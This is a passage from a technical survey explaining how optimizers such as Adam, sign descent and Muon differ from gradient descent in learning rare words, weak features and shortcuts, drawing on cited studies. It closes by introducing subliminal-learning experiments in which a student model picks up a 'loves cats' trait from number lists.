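Each word in a language model's vocabulary (strictly, each token) has its own vector of weights in the output layer, so it is clear which gradient coordinates belong to which word. A rare word contributes little to the gradient of its vector. Rare words are therefore the clearest case in which one part of Adam speeds up the learning of an identifiable feature.

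### A loss weighted by word frequency

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the $k$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the most common one makes up about 9% of the text and the thousandth about 0.009%. The words beyond the first thousand are individually rare, but together they make up about a third of the text. Learning them slowly therefore affects much more of the data than in a problem with two classes split 99 to 1, where slow learning of the rare class affects only 1%.

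Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, explain the consequence with a deliberately simple model. Each word $k$ has one parameter $w_k$, an error of $\tfrac12 w_k^2$ and a frequency $\pi_k$. The loss is the average error over the text:

$$L(w) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \tfrac12 w_k^2$$

The gradient coordinate for word $k$ is $\pi_k w_k$, so after $t$ steps of gradient descent

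$$w_k^{(t)} = (1-\eta\,\pi_k)^t\, w_k^{(0)}$$

The most common word limits the learning rate, because its parameter diverges if $\eta$ exceeds $2/\pi_1$. At $\eta = 1/\pi_1$, gradient descent fits that word in one step and multiplies the parameter of the $k$-th most common word by $1 - 1/k$ at every step. The thousandth word needs 1,000 steps to shrink its parameter to 37% of its starting value, and the 50,000th needs 50,000 steps. Sign descent moves every parameter by $\eta$ regardless of the word's frequency. If all parameters start at 1 and $\eta$ is 0.01, they all reach zero after 100 steps.

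In this model the curvature for word $k$ is also $\pi_k$, so words with large gradients also have large curvatures, which is when dividing by the gradient's size helps most. In a real output layer, this match develops during training. Kunstner and colleagues show that before training every word's vector has the same curvature, although the gradients already differ. Once the model gives the correct word a probability $p$, the gradient for word $k$ is roughly proportional to $(1-p)\,\pi_k$ and the curvature to $p(1-p)\,\pi_k$, so both scale with frequency, at least for words that aren't extremely rare.

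### The loss of common and rare words

To look for this delay in a real model, Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, with about half a million tokens per batch. They divided the vocabulary by frequency into ten groups, each covering about 10% of the text. Adam reduced the loss in every group, while SGD reduced it for common words but hardly changed it for rare ones. After 15,000 steps, SGD's loss on the rarest group was still higher than before training. A likely reason is that probabilities sum to 1, so learning to expect common words initially lowers the probability of rare ones. The validation loss showed the same pattern.

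Text differs from other data in many ways, so they also created the imbalance in images. They took the ten classes of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images per class, and added 10,240 classes with five images each. The new images were copies of old ones with a small barcode in the corner, and the digit and barcode together determined the class. Half the data belonged to common classes and half to rare ones. When they trained a small convolutional network on this data, gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam made progress on both.

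To check whether the barcodes were simply hard to read, Kunstner and colleagues trained the same network on only the barcoded images, where all classes are equally common. Both optimizers reached negligible error within 200 steps. They got a similar result when they trained a ResNet on two subsets of ImageNet, each with about 10,000 photographs. SGD and Adam did about equally well on the subset with ten images in every class, but SGD fell behind on the one whose class sizes followed Zipf's law.

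The delay appears even in a linear classifier trained on random inputs with unrelated labels. But it disappears if the inputs are nearly orthogonal, because each example then changes the weights in its own direction and gradient descent learns every example at the same speed. Imbalance slows gradient descent only when examples of the same class change the weights in similar directions, so that their gradients add up to a large total for a common class. The internal representations of transformers overlap in this way.

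### Which part of Adam removes the delay

Kunstner and colleagues then trained the last layer of a small transformer with gradient descent, normalized gradient descent, sign descent and Adam. They ran the first three with and without momentum, and computed every gradient on the full dataset. Momentum and normalization helped narrow the difference between common and rare words, but replacing the gradient with its sign narrowed it more and worked about as well as Adam. The results were similar for the whole transformer, the linear classifier and the network for barcoded digits. So sign descent and Adam learn rare words faster here because they equalize step sizes across coordinates.

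If frequency is the cause, giving rare words more weight in the loss should also help SGD. Kunstner and colleagues multiplied each word's loss by $1/\sqrt{\pi_k}$, which improved SGD in all four problems they tried, including two with images. Multiplying by $1/\pi_k$ instead helped in two problems and did worse in the others, probably because it trains the model for a quite different objective. Reweighting did not help Adam.

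These experiments support the weakest sense of "drives", that per-coordinate scaling makes the model learn rare words sooner. When Kunstner and colleagues ran gradient descent on a small linear problem for 10,000 steps, it eventually fitted every class. On a large model, however, training may end long before that happens.

### How the delay grows with the vocabulary

*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) calculates how many steps gradient descent and sign descent need as the vocabulary grows. A bigram model predicts the next word from the current word alone. The paper's model is linear, with a squared loss and a separate weight for every pair of words. The curvature of the loss along each weight is the frequency of the first word in the pair, and the weight's initial distance from its solution is the probability that the second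 word follows the first.

They assume that both kinds of frequency fall off as $1/k^\alpha$, where $\alpha = 1$ is Zipf's law, and count the steps until a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the initial excess loss remains. With a vocabulary of $d$ words, the number of steps grows as follows:

| Word frequencies | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha < 1/2$ | $d^{\,\alpha}$ | no growth |
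| $1/2 < \alpha < 1$ | $d^{\,\alpha}$ | $\sqrt d$ |
| $\alpha = 1$ (Zipf's law) | $d^{\,1-\varepsilon}$ | $\sqrt d$ |
| $\alpha > 1$ | no growth | $\sqrt d$ |

Zipf's law is the worst case for gradient descent when $\varepsilon$ is small, because the rarest words contribute little to the loss if frequencies fall off faster, and word frequencies are more equal if they fall off more slowly. The advantage of sign descent also depends on the data. It needs fewer steps than gradient descent under Zipf's law, but more when $\alpha > 1$ and the vocabulary is large enough.

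Sign descent slows as the vocabulary grows because its weights don't converge at a constant step size $\eta$. Each weight ends up oscillating within about $\eta$ of its solution, and the errors of $d$ such weights add up to roughly $d\eta^2/4$ for each current word. To keep this sum small, $\eta$ must shrink as $1/\sqrt d$, so the largest weights take about $\sqrt d$ steps to reach their solutions.

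Kunstner's talk slides, *Adam, Gradient Descent and Zipf's law*, put the speedup at a factor of 100 for 10,000 words, the ratio of $d$ to $\sqrt d$. The formulas give a smaller advantage when their constants are included. Reducing the excess loss to 10% takes about 2,000 steps of gradient descent and 115 of sign descent, a factor of about 17. Gradient descent scales better for a rough solution that leaves more than half of the excess loss. On real word pairs from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the number of steps grew with the vocabulary about as predicted.

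The squared loss makes the weights independent of one another. Language models instead use a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so raising one word's score lowers the probability of every other word. Yadav and colleagues prove that the delay survives this coupling. They started with a one-layer transformer and simplified it step by step, freezing all but the output layer, removing attention and finally giving every input word the same vector. Sign descent kept its lead throughout. What remained was a model with one score $\theta_k$ per word that learns only how common each word is. The gradient is

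$$\nabla L = \mathrm{softmax}(\theta) - \pi$$

With 10,000 words, all probabilities start at 0.0001. Under Zipf's law, the 5,000th most common word should end up twice as likely as the 10,000th, so their scores must move apart by $\log 2$, or 0.69. But their gradient coordinates differ by only 0.00001. At a learning rate of 2, gradient descent needs at least 34,000 steps to separate them.

Yadav and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the number of steps gradient descent needs in this model. For a fixed learning rate and a small target error, the bound grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size. They also prove that the error of sign descent after $T$ steps is at most $(\log d)^2 \log T/(4T)$. With 10,000 words, the error starts at about 2.6. After 1,000 steps, sign descent is guaranteed an error below 0.15, while the corresponding guarantee for gradient descent is 2.5.

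Adam does about as well as sign descent in this model, but nobody has proved why. Yadav and colleagues show that an existing theory of Adam's advantage, based on the curvature of separate coordinates, gives Adam no better guarantee here than gradient descent.

### Small batches bring frequency back

These proofs use exact gradients. In real training, most rare words are absent from most batches, and Adam then no longer ignores frequency. Suppose that a batch has $B$ tokens and that each occurrence of word $k$ contributes the same amount to one of its coordinates. The average gradient is then proportional to $\pi_k$, and the average squared gradient to $\pi_k^2 + \pi_k/B$. If $\beta_2$ is close enough to 1 for $v$ to cover many occurrences, Adam's average step is about

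$$\eta\,\frac{\pi_k}{\sqrt{\pi_k^2 + \pi_k/B}} = \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{1 + 1/(B\pi_k)}}$$

Here $B\pi_k$ is the average number of occurrences per batch. A word that occurs 100 times per batch moves at nearly the full rate $\eta$, while one that occurs once in 100 batches moves at a tenth of $\eta$. For words this rare, a hundredfold drop in frequency slows Adam tenfold and SGD a hundredfold. The term $\pi_k/B$ agrees with a bound by Glentis and colleagues, who prove that the squared gradient of a word's output vector is at least roughly proportional to $\pi_k/B$ when the model hasn't yet learned the word well.

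Wang and colleagues find the same square root in their November 2026 analysis of sign descent. When noise dominates, the average sign of a gradient coordinate is proportional to its mean divided by the standard deviation of its noise. If the variance of the noise is proportional to the curvature $\lambda$, a feature's learning speed is proportional to $\sqrt\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$. A feature with a thousandth of the curvature then takes about 32 times as long to learn, instead of 1,000 times. The tradeoff is that sign descent takes longer to remove the effects of earlier noise.

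On the harder tasks, sign descent gets a lower error than SGD from the same data, and the difference can be large. With $s = 0.3$ and $q = 4$, for example, using ten times as much data reduces the error by a factor of 3.5 for sign descent and 2 for SGD. The theory requires frequencies that fall off faster than Zipf's law, so these rates don't apply directly to words.

It also treats the noise as Gaussian, which suits common words better than rare ones. In the model that learns only word frequencies, a word missing from a batch always has a positive gradient coordinate, so sign descent lowers its score by a full step. Only the nine most common of the 10,000 words appear in more than half of all batches of 64 tokens, so sign descent lowers the scores of nearly all words at most steps, whatever their true frequencies. Yadav and colleagues found that sign descent did worse than SGD with batches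 of 64 and 1,024 tokens, and better only with 32,768. Taking the sign of each batch's gradient is therefore a poor stand-in for Adam for studying how a model learns rare words from small batches.

SGD can also learn rare words well from small batches. Srećković and colleagues split the loss by word frequency in their runs with 64 and 1,024 sequences per batch. Both SGD and Adam learned common words faster than rare ones in every run. With large batches, SGD was behind Adam in every frequency group and furthest behind on rare words. This extra lag on rare words disappeared with small batches, though the text was just as unbalanced. They conclude that imbalance alone doesn't produce a gap between SGD and Adam.

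One possible reason is that the small batches allowed sixteen times as many steps for the same amount of text. In the frequency-weighted model, gradient descent's progress on rare words depends on the number of steps. At $\eta = 1/\pi_1$, the parameter of the 10,000th most common word would fall to 78% of its starting value in 2,500 steps, but to 2% in 40,000. This can explain the result only if SGD doesn't need a proportionally lower learning rate with small batches.

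### Data without rare classes

Rare classes don't fully explain Adam's lead over SGD, since the lead persists on genome data. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap*, SGD's final loss on those data was about 11% higher than Adam's with 256 sequences per batch. SGD's error was also about 20% higher than Adam's for a model that predicts a chemical property of molecules, which is a regression task and has no classes.

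Rare classes don't always give Adam a lead over SGD either. The same study first reproduced the gap between the two optimizers for a vision transformer on ImageNet photographs with Zipf-like class sizes. It then added gradient clipping and updated the architecture, for example by replacing the first linear layer with convolutions. The gap in training loss shrank from 0.183 to 0.012, and SGD was ahead for most of the run. Because several things changed at once, it's unclear which one narrowed the gap. The study also reports only the average loss, so SGD may still have learned the rare classes later than Adam did.

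Word frequency is therefore one of several causes of Adam's advantage. It is probably a large one for text, since using Adam for only the output layer closed 69% of the gap in a 50-million-parameter model. But that figure doesn't isolate the effect of rare words, because Adam changes more in that layer than the balance between common and rare words.

### Are rare words a good model for rare behaviors?

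Kunstner and colleagues suggest that the same explanation might apply beyond words. Whole sentences, and the rules a reader needs to understand a paragraph, may also have heavy-tailed frequencies, and Adam could help a model learn them if its intermediate layers represent them. The researchers did not test this.

Each word has its own row or column in the output and input layers, so the imbalance between common and rare words corresponds to an imbalance between individual parameters, which Adam scales separately. Kunstner only hypothesizes that, in the layers in between, gradients from different examples form clusters of unequal size.

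Sign descent's advantage on rare features depends heavily on whether each feature aligns with a single parameter. Suppose the descent direction pulls a common feature with strength 100 and a rare one with strength 1. If each feature has its own parameter, the direction is $(100, 1)$, and sign descent takes the step $(1, 1)$, which advances both features equally. Now suppose both features use both parameters, the common one along $(1, 1)$ and the rare one along $(1, -1)$. The direction is then $(101, 99)$. The sign step is again $(1, 1)$, but it now advances only the common feature, whereas gradient descent would make a little progress on the rare one too. Sign descent starts learning the rare feature only once the common one is almost fitted. This misalignment also explains why sign descent lost some of its advantage when Wang and colleagues rotated the features. Muon doesn't depend on this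 alignment in the same way, because it equalizes directions of a matrix instead of single entries.

A feature can also be weak but common. Suppose one feature contributes 0.01 to a gradient coordinate in every batch, and another contributes 1 to a different coordinate in one batch out of 100. Their average gradients are equal, so SGD moves both parameters equally far over time. Adam, with $v$ averaged over many batches, moves the first parameter by $\eta$ per step and the second by an average of $0.1\,\eta$. Relative to SGD, it therefore amplifies the first feature ten times as much as the second. The first feature is like a slight stylistic preference that runs through all of the training data, and the second is like a rare word.

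## When several features fit the data, does the optimizer decide which is learned?

A model that is slow to learn a rare word can still learn it with more training. More training may not help when two features explain the same data, because once the model fits the data with one of them, the gradient for learning the other nearly vanishes. Researchers call an optimizer's tendency toward one of several solutions with equal training loss its implicit bias, because nothing in the loss favors that solution.

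### Two kinds of margin

Researchers can say most exactly where each optimizer ends up in linear classification. A linear classifier with weights $w$ gives an example $x_i$ with label $y_i = \pm 1$ the score $y_i\, w\cdot x_i$, which is positive if the classification is right. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. Once every score is positive, doubling $w$ doubles the scores and lowers the loss, so the weights grow forever and only their direction settles. That direction determines how the classifier labels new examples.

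The margin is the smallest score divided by the size of the weights:

$$\gamma_p(w) = \frac{\min_i\; y_i\, w\cdot x_i}{\lVert w\rVert_p}$$

With $p=2$ the size is the Euclidean length, and with $p=\infty$ (the maximum norm) it is the largest absolute weight. Gradient descent approaches the direction with the largest Euclidean margin. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam instead approaches the direction with the largest max-norm margin, as sign descent does. The proof covers full-batch training with $\epsilon = 0$.

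The difference comes from how each optimizer measures the size of a step. Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss most for a given Euclidean length, while sign descent takes the one that lowers it most for a given largest change in any weight. Late in training, the examples with the smallest scores make up nearly all of the loss, so each optimizer mostly raises those scores, using the smallest change to the weights by its own measure.

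Suppose every positive example is $(2, 1)$ and every negative one is $(-2, -1)$. Either feature alone separates the classes, but the first is twice as large. Starting from zero, gradient descent always moves along $(2,1)$ and sign descent along $(1,1)$.

| Optimizer | Direction of the weights | Euclidean margin | Max-norm margin | $w\cdot x$ for $x = (1, -1.5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $(2, 1)$ | 2.24 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
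| Sign descent | $(1, 1)$ | 2.12 | 3 | −0.5 |

Both classifiers fit the training data perfectly, but they give different predictions for a new example in which the two features conflict. The prediction matches the strong feature after gradient descent and the weak one after sign descent. The contrast is larger when there are many weak features. If each example has one input of 10 and a hundred inputs of 0.05, the strong input accounts for 99.75% of the score after gradient descent, but only 67% after sign descent.

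### Adam's bias depends on $\epsilon$ and on the batch size

Adam's bias is less fixed than the theorem suggests. On separable data the gradient shrinks toward zero, so it eventually falls below any positive $\epsilon$. Adam's steps then become proportional to the gradient, and the weights turn toward the Euclidean solution.

Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculate how long full-batch Adam takes to turn from the max-norm solution toward the Euclidean one when the learning rate falls as $1/t^a$. For $a$ between 1/3 and 1, the steps become gradient-like after a number of iterations proportional to $(\log(1/\epsilon))^{1/(1-a)}$, but the classifier still nearly maximizes the max-norm margin at that point. Getting close to the Euclidean solution takes a number of iterations that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$. With $a = 1/2$ and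 the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, the steps become gradient-like after about 340 iterations, before constant factors, while getting close to the Euclidean solution takes some power of a hundred million. The turn is slow because the weight vector is already long by then and later steps are tiny. In this setting, $\epsilon$ therefore determines the limit but has little influence on the solution a realistic run reaches. When the turn does happen, it can improve or worsen accuracy on new data long after the training error has reached zero.

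The batch size matters much sooner. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, trained linear classifiers with Adam on one example at a time. One of their datasets has four examples, all with the label +1:

$$(1,1,1,1),\quad (2,2,2,-2),\quad (3,3,-3,-3),\quad (4,-4,4,-4)$$

Within each example, all entries have the same size, so a single example's gradient is equally large in every coordinate. Adam's denominator is therefore the same for all parameters, and Adam scales every coordinate equally. In a full batch, differences in sign between examples make their gradients partly cancel in some coordinates but not in others. The total gradient then differs in size across coordinates, and Adam equalizes those sizes. Baek and colleagues prove that, on such data, Adam reaches the Euclidean solution when trained on single examples and the max-norm solution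 when trained on full batches.

On ten random points in 50 dimensions, single-example Adam converged to neither the max-norm nor the Euclidean solution, but it came closer to the Euclidean one than full-batch Adam did. Signum keeps its max-norm bias at any batch size if its momentum constant is close enough to 1. Sign descent is therefore a good model of Adam's bias for large batches but a doubtful one for small batches, where Adam's denominator mostly reflects the variation between examples.

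### Simple and richer features

Neural networks trained with SGD often rely on a simple feature even when a more complex one would predict better, a tendency known as simplicity bias. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines whether Adam reduces this bias. In its toy problem, one class is a single cluster on the left and the other is two clusters on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but a bent boundary that also uses height separates them better.

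Gradient descent on a two-layer network provably learns the vertical line. Every neuron ends up pointing along the horizontal axis, because the gradient is larger in that direction. Sign descent moves both weights of a neuron equally far, so neurons that push the output toward the two-cluster class end up pointing diagonally up or down, which bends the boundary. In a run with 5,000 samples, the bend raised test accuracy by only 0.32 percentage points at a comparable training loss.

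The differences were much larger on data in which a shortcut fails at test time. In one task, zeros had a red patch in the corner, ones and twos had a green patch, and the test images swapped the colors. In another, called Dominoes, the top half of each image was a handwritten digit that matched the label 95% of the time, and the bottom half was a car or truck that always matched it. The third used strings of binary inputs in which a complex rule always gives the label and a simple rule usually does.

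| Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Colored patches, accuracy with colors swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| Dominoes, accuracy on the worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Dominoes, same after retraining the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Binary inputs, how well the last layer can recover the complex rule (correlation) | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Binary inputs, same for the simple rule | 0.78 | 0.36 |

In the Dominoes task, both networks mostly followed the digit when the two halves disagreed. But retraining only the last layer raised the SGD network's accuracy from under 1% to 71%, so the network had learned much about vehicles that it wasn't using. Here the optimizer affected how much the network relied on a feature more than whether the network had learned that feature. The comparison on binary inputs is the cleanest of the three, because it compares the optimizers at the lowest training loss that both reached.

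Adam also had better worst-group accuracy on four standard benchmarks with misleading features, two of images and two of text. The models were classifiers, and the study didn't include any models trained to generate text. Vasudeva and colleagues don't claim that richer features are always better, since a simple solution can generalize well when the test data resemble the training data.

### Learning the feature or memorizing the noise

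A network can also fit its training data by memorizing meaningless details of each example. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when networks trained with Adam do this. In the paper's model, each image has two patches. One contains the true feature, which occupies a single coordinate, and the other is mostly random noise spread over many coordinates.

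A simplified example with 1,000 images and a linear score illustrates the main idea. The true feature has strength 1 in every image, and each image has 100 noise pixels of size 0.1 that no other image shares. The table shows how much the true feature and the noise each raise one image's score, assuming all images still have about equal influence on the gradient.

| Optimizer | From the true feature | From the image's own noise |
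|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, one full-batch step | $\eta$ | $0.001\,\eta$ |
| Sign descent, one full-batch step | $\eta$ | $10\,\eta$ |
| Sign descent, 100 steps with batches of 10 | $100\,\eta$ | $10\,\eta$ |

Gradient descent barely changes the noise weights, because all 1,000 images contribute to the gradient of the true feature and only one contributes to the gradient of each noise pixel. Full-batch sign descent moves all 100 noise weights by a full step despite this difference. With batches of 10, each image appears in only one of the 100 batches, so its noise weights move once while the feature's weight moves 100 times.

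Like an extremely rare word, the noise in a single image appears in very little of the training data. Equal steps speed up the learning of both, and the optimizer has no information about which will be useful later.

Tang and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-layer convolutional network. With large batches, Adam and AdamW both fit the training data but do badly on new images, even with weight decay. With small batches and suitable weight decay, which removes the remaining noise, both reach nearly zero test error. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the test error of two standard networks rose sharply at large batch sizes. In the researchers' synthetic data, where they could measure the noise directly, memorizing it caused the poor test results, though the CIFAR-10 results alone don't prove that the same thing happened there. AdamW was also easier to use because it tolerated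 a weight decay of 0.5, while ordinary Adam failed above 0.05.

None of these experiments used language models. In pretraining, a language model trains on most passages only once or a few times, so it has less opportunity to memorize their noise. Fine-tuning for several epochs on a small dataset is closer to the setting of the theory.

### Muon equalizes directions instead of coordinates

Per-coordinate scaling helps a weak feature most when the feature has parameters of its own. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes that condition within each weight matrix. It computes the momentum matrix $M$ and factors it by singular value decomposition into perpendicular directions with strengths on the diagonal of $\Sigma$. It then sets all nonzero strengths to 1:

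$$M = U\Sigma V^\top \qquad\qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, U V^\top$$

In practice a few matrix multiplications approximate the result, and Adam usually still trains the embeddings and the output layer. Suppose that a common feature pulls a 2 × 2 matrix with strength 100 and a rare one with strength 1, and that both use all four entries:

$$M = 100\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + 1\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}50.5&49.5\\49.5&50.5\end{pmatrix}$$

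Every entry is positive, so Signum advances only the common feature. Muon's step is the identity matrix, which is the sum of the two patterns with equal weight, so it advances both features at the same rate.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, tested whether the optimizer affects which facts a language model learns. They trained a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared in the training data far more often than others. The model learned the facts about frequent people almost perfectly, whether trained with SGD with momentum, Adam or Muon. For rare people, it did worst with SGD, and it learned faster and more evenly with Muon than with Adam.

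Muon helped most in the matrices where transformers are thought to store facts. On ordinary web text, using Muon for the feed-forward layers and for the value and output matrices of attention gave 94% of the improvement over Adam, and using it only for the query and key matrices gave 9%. The pattern was similar for people who appeared rarely in the data.

The total improvement of 0.36 in the loss after 10,000 steps in that experiment is probably not typical. When Eschenhagen and colleagues tuned both optimizers on models with 320 million parameters, Muon's lead over AdamW was about 0.08 with the same batch size and the usual training budget, and about 0.01 with eight times as many tokens. At 1.5 billion parameters it was about 0.05. An undertuned baseline might explain part of the 0.36, but it would not explain why the gain was concentrated in particular matrices.

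In a one-layer model of fact storage, Wang and colleagues proved that a step of simplified Muon learns all facts almost equally well, regardless of which vectors represent them. Under sign descent, some facts can be learned much less well than others if their vectors share coordinates.

### When equal treatment of features backfires

Learning several features at once isn't always an advantage. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added a single bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, at a position that indicated the digit. When they later moved the pixel to the position for a different digit, the network trained with SGD predicted the handwritten digit more often than the one the pixel indicated, while the network trained with Muon predicted the pixel's digit more often.

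When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits without it, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. SGD also beat Adam in one version of the test, so Vasudeva and colleagues' finding that Adam handles shortcuts better doesn't hold for all data.

Two-layer linear networks suggest an explanation. Starting from small weights, gradient descent learns features one after another, strongest first, in a time proportional to $1/s$ for a feature of strength $s$. Simplified Muon learns all of them at the same speed, in a time proportional to $\sqrt s$. If one feature is four times as strong as another, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weaker one, while Muon learns the weaker one in half the time. SGD therefore helps when the useful feature is stronger than the shortcut and hurts when it is weaker. The apparent preference for simple features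 may largely be a preference for strong ones, since the shortcuts in these datasets are often both simple and strong.

Dragutinović and colleagues also found that Muon can generalize worse than SGD when one rule underlies many cases. A small two-layer transformer learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of +1, +2, +3, −1 or −3. After training with SGD, but not with Muon, it could also count in steps of −2, almost as well as in steps of +2. In a second task, a linear network translated between seven input formats and seven output formats and saw only 14 of the 49 combinations. The network trained with SGD learned a common representation that also worked for the other 35, while the one trained with simplified Muon memorized the combinations separately. Both networks fitted the training data perfectly, so the difference was not just a delay in learning, at least on this toy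 task.

Muon looks better in larger models trained on natural data. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two image classifiers and language models with 124 million and 354 million parameters, tuning the learning rate separately for each optimizer. The language models trained with Muon had lower perplexity on text with typing errors and after fine-tuning on three sets of instructions. In the image models, Muon had the best average accuracy on corrupted photographs and matched or beat the other optimizers on four new classification tasks.

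These comparisons used the same training budget for each optimizer but did not match their losses. Muon usually reaches a lower loss on the same budget, so part of its lead may come from better-trained models rather than different features. Measuring the activations gives more specific evidence. Their effective rank, roughly the number of directions that contribute substantially to them, averaged 16.0 for Muon and 11.1 for Adam in the smaller language model. In an image transformer, it was 6.9 for Muon, 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam. Adam's features were the least varied of the three by this measure, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that SGD learns simple features and Adam learns rich ones.

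The two studies are compatible because success on the toy tasks depends on finding one shared rule from a few cases, while natural images and text contain many useful features. Nobody has yet tested at scale whether Muon makes language models worse at finding shared rules.

### Fine-tuning with a different optimizer

Most open models were trained with Adam, so anyone who fine-tunes one with Muon combines the biases of two optimizers. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) trained two 561-million-parameter language models on about 11 billion tokens, one with Adam and one with Muon, then fine-tuned both on Wikipedia text. The table shows the perplexity after fine-tuning as a fraction of the perplexity before it, at the best learning rate.

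| Fine-tuning | Model pretrained with Muon | Model pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, all weights | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam, all weights | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| Muon, LoRA | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Adam, LoRA | 0.733 | 0.721 |

Keeping the same optimizer worked best in both cases. The best learning rate was also lower after a switch, which suggests that large steps from a different optimizer damage what the model has already learned. LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, reduced the penalty for switching by 39% for the Muon model and 78% for the Adam model.

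Llama 2-7B, a larger model pretrained with Adam, showed the same pattern in mathematics. With full fine-tuning, Adam got 61.7% of answers right and Muon 57.4%, but with LoRA both got 59.6%. On commonsense questions, there was no gap even with full fine-tuning. These scores don't show which features changed, but they make it risky to attribute the outcome of fine-tuning to the fine-tuning optimizer alone.

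To connect the penalty to implicit bias, Qu and colleagues exactly solved a regression with a single example. For the input $(2,1)$ and the target 1, sign descent ends at the weights $(1/3, 1/3)$, which have the smallest possible maximum. Muon ends at $(0.4, 0.2)$, which has the smallest spectral norm, the matrix counterpart of length. These are the same two directions as in the margin example. Gradient descent would also end at $(0.4, 0.2)$, because the gradient of one example has only one direction and Muon has nothing to equalize. The example shows how Adam differs from Muon, but not how Muon differs from SGD.

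### Does the choice of coordinates matter?

If Adam's advantage depends on how features line up with individual parameters, changing the coordinates should remove some of it. One test is to have the optimizer adjust a vector $u$ while the model uses the weights $w = Ru$, where $R$ is a fixed rotation. The model can still represent the same functions, and SGD takes the same path in terms of $w$ because the rotation cancels. Adam's path changes because it now scales mixtures of the original parameters.

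In *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-Geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2025) tested Adam on GPT-2 with the parameter coordinates rotated. Adam learned much more slowly after the rotation, and did worse than AdaSGD, a variant that uses one scale for all parameters. This is evidence that Adam exploits something about the original coordinates, which no theory that ignores the choice of coordinates can explain.

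Their own explanation uses the sum of the absolute values of all entries of the Hessian. A smaller sum guarantees faster progress for sign descent. Rotating a simple Hessian by 45 degrees increases the sum:

$$\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}50.5&49.5\\49.5&50.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The curvatures are still 100 and 1, but the sum rises from 101 to 200, so the guarantee for sign descent requires about twice as many steps. Xie and colleagues found that this sum also increased in the experiments where rotation slowed Adam.

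*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) applies a stricter standard, that a good explanation should predict which rotations help Adam as well as which harm it. The paper tests three existing assumptions on GPT-2, including a closely related one about smoothness in the maximum norm, and concludes that better ones are needed. Both papers measure how well the model trains, not which features it learns, although researchers can use a similar rotation to test whether a student model picks up a hidden trait.

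The coordinates of a model's activations offer more direct evidence about its representations. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) studies the vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. In principle, no coordinate of this vector should be special, because the neighboring weight matrices could undo any rotation of it. But in trained models, a few coordinates have far larger values than the rest. The paper rules out layer normalization and rounding errors as the source and tentatively attributes the large values to Adam's per-coordinate scaling.

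*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul et al., 2024) tested that explanation with OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before applying Adam's scaling and then rotates the result back. The paper measured outliers by kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. Together with a change to the attention formula, OrthoAdam reduced the kurtosis of the activations from 1,657 to 3.1. This is strong evidence that the coordinates in which Adam scales gradients affect the activations inside a language model. But an outlier coordinate is not a concept, and a model without outliers could represent the same features along other directions.

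## Does a model need an adaptive optimizer to pick up a hidden trait?

The trait a model picks up through subliminal learning has a more obvious meaning than an outlier activation, and researchers can measure it by asking the model a question. The strongest claim about any part of Adam is that a language model can't acquire this trait without per-coordinate scaling.

### Learning to love cats from numbers

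In the standard experiment, researchers give a chat model, the teacher, a system prompt, which is an instruction that comes before the conversation. The prompt starts "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." They ask the teacher to continue short lists of three-digit numbers and discard every answer that contains anything else. They then fine-tune another copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists without the prompt. Afterwards the student names the cat as its favorite animal far more often than before.

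Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025. Blank and colleagues studied it mainly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, which they trained on 10,000 lists for two epochs with AdamW and rank-8 LoRA. They asked the student for its favorite animal in 50 wordings. Cats made up 2.0% of the answers before training and 67.7% afterwards. That is an average over six random seeds, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 86%, so single runs vary a lot.

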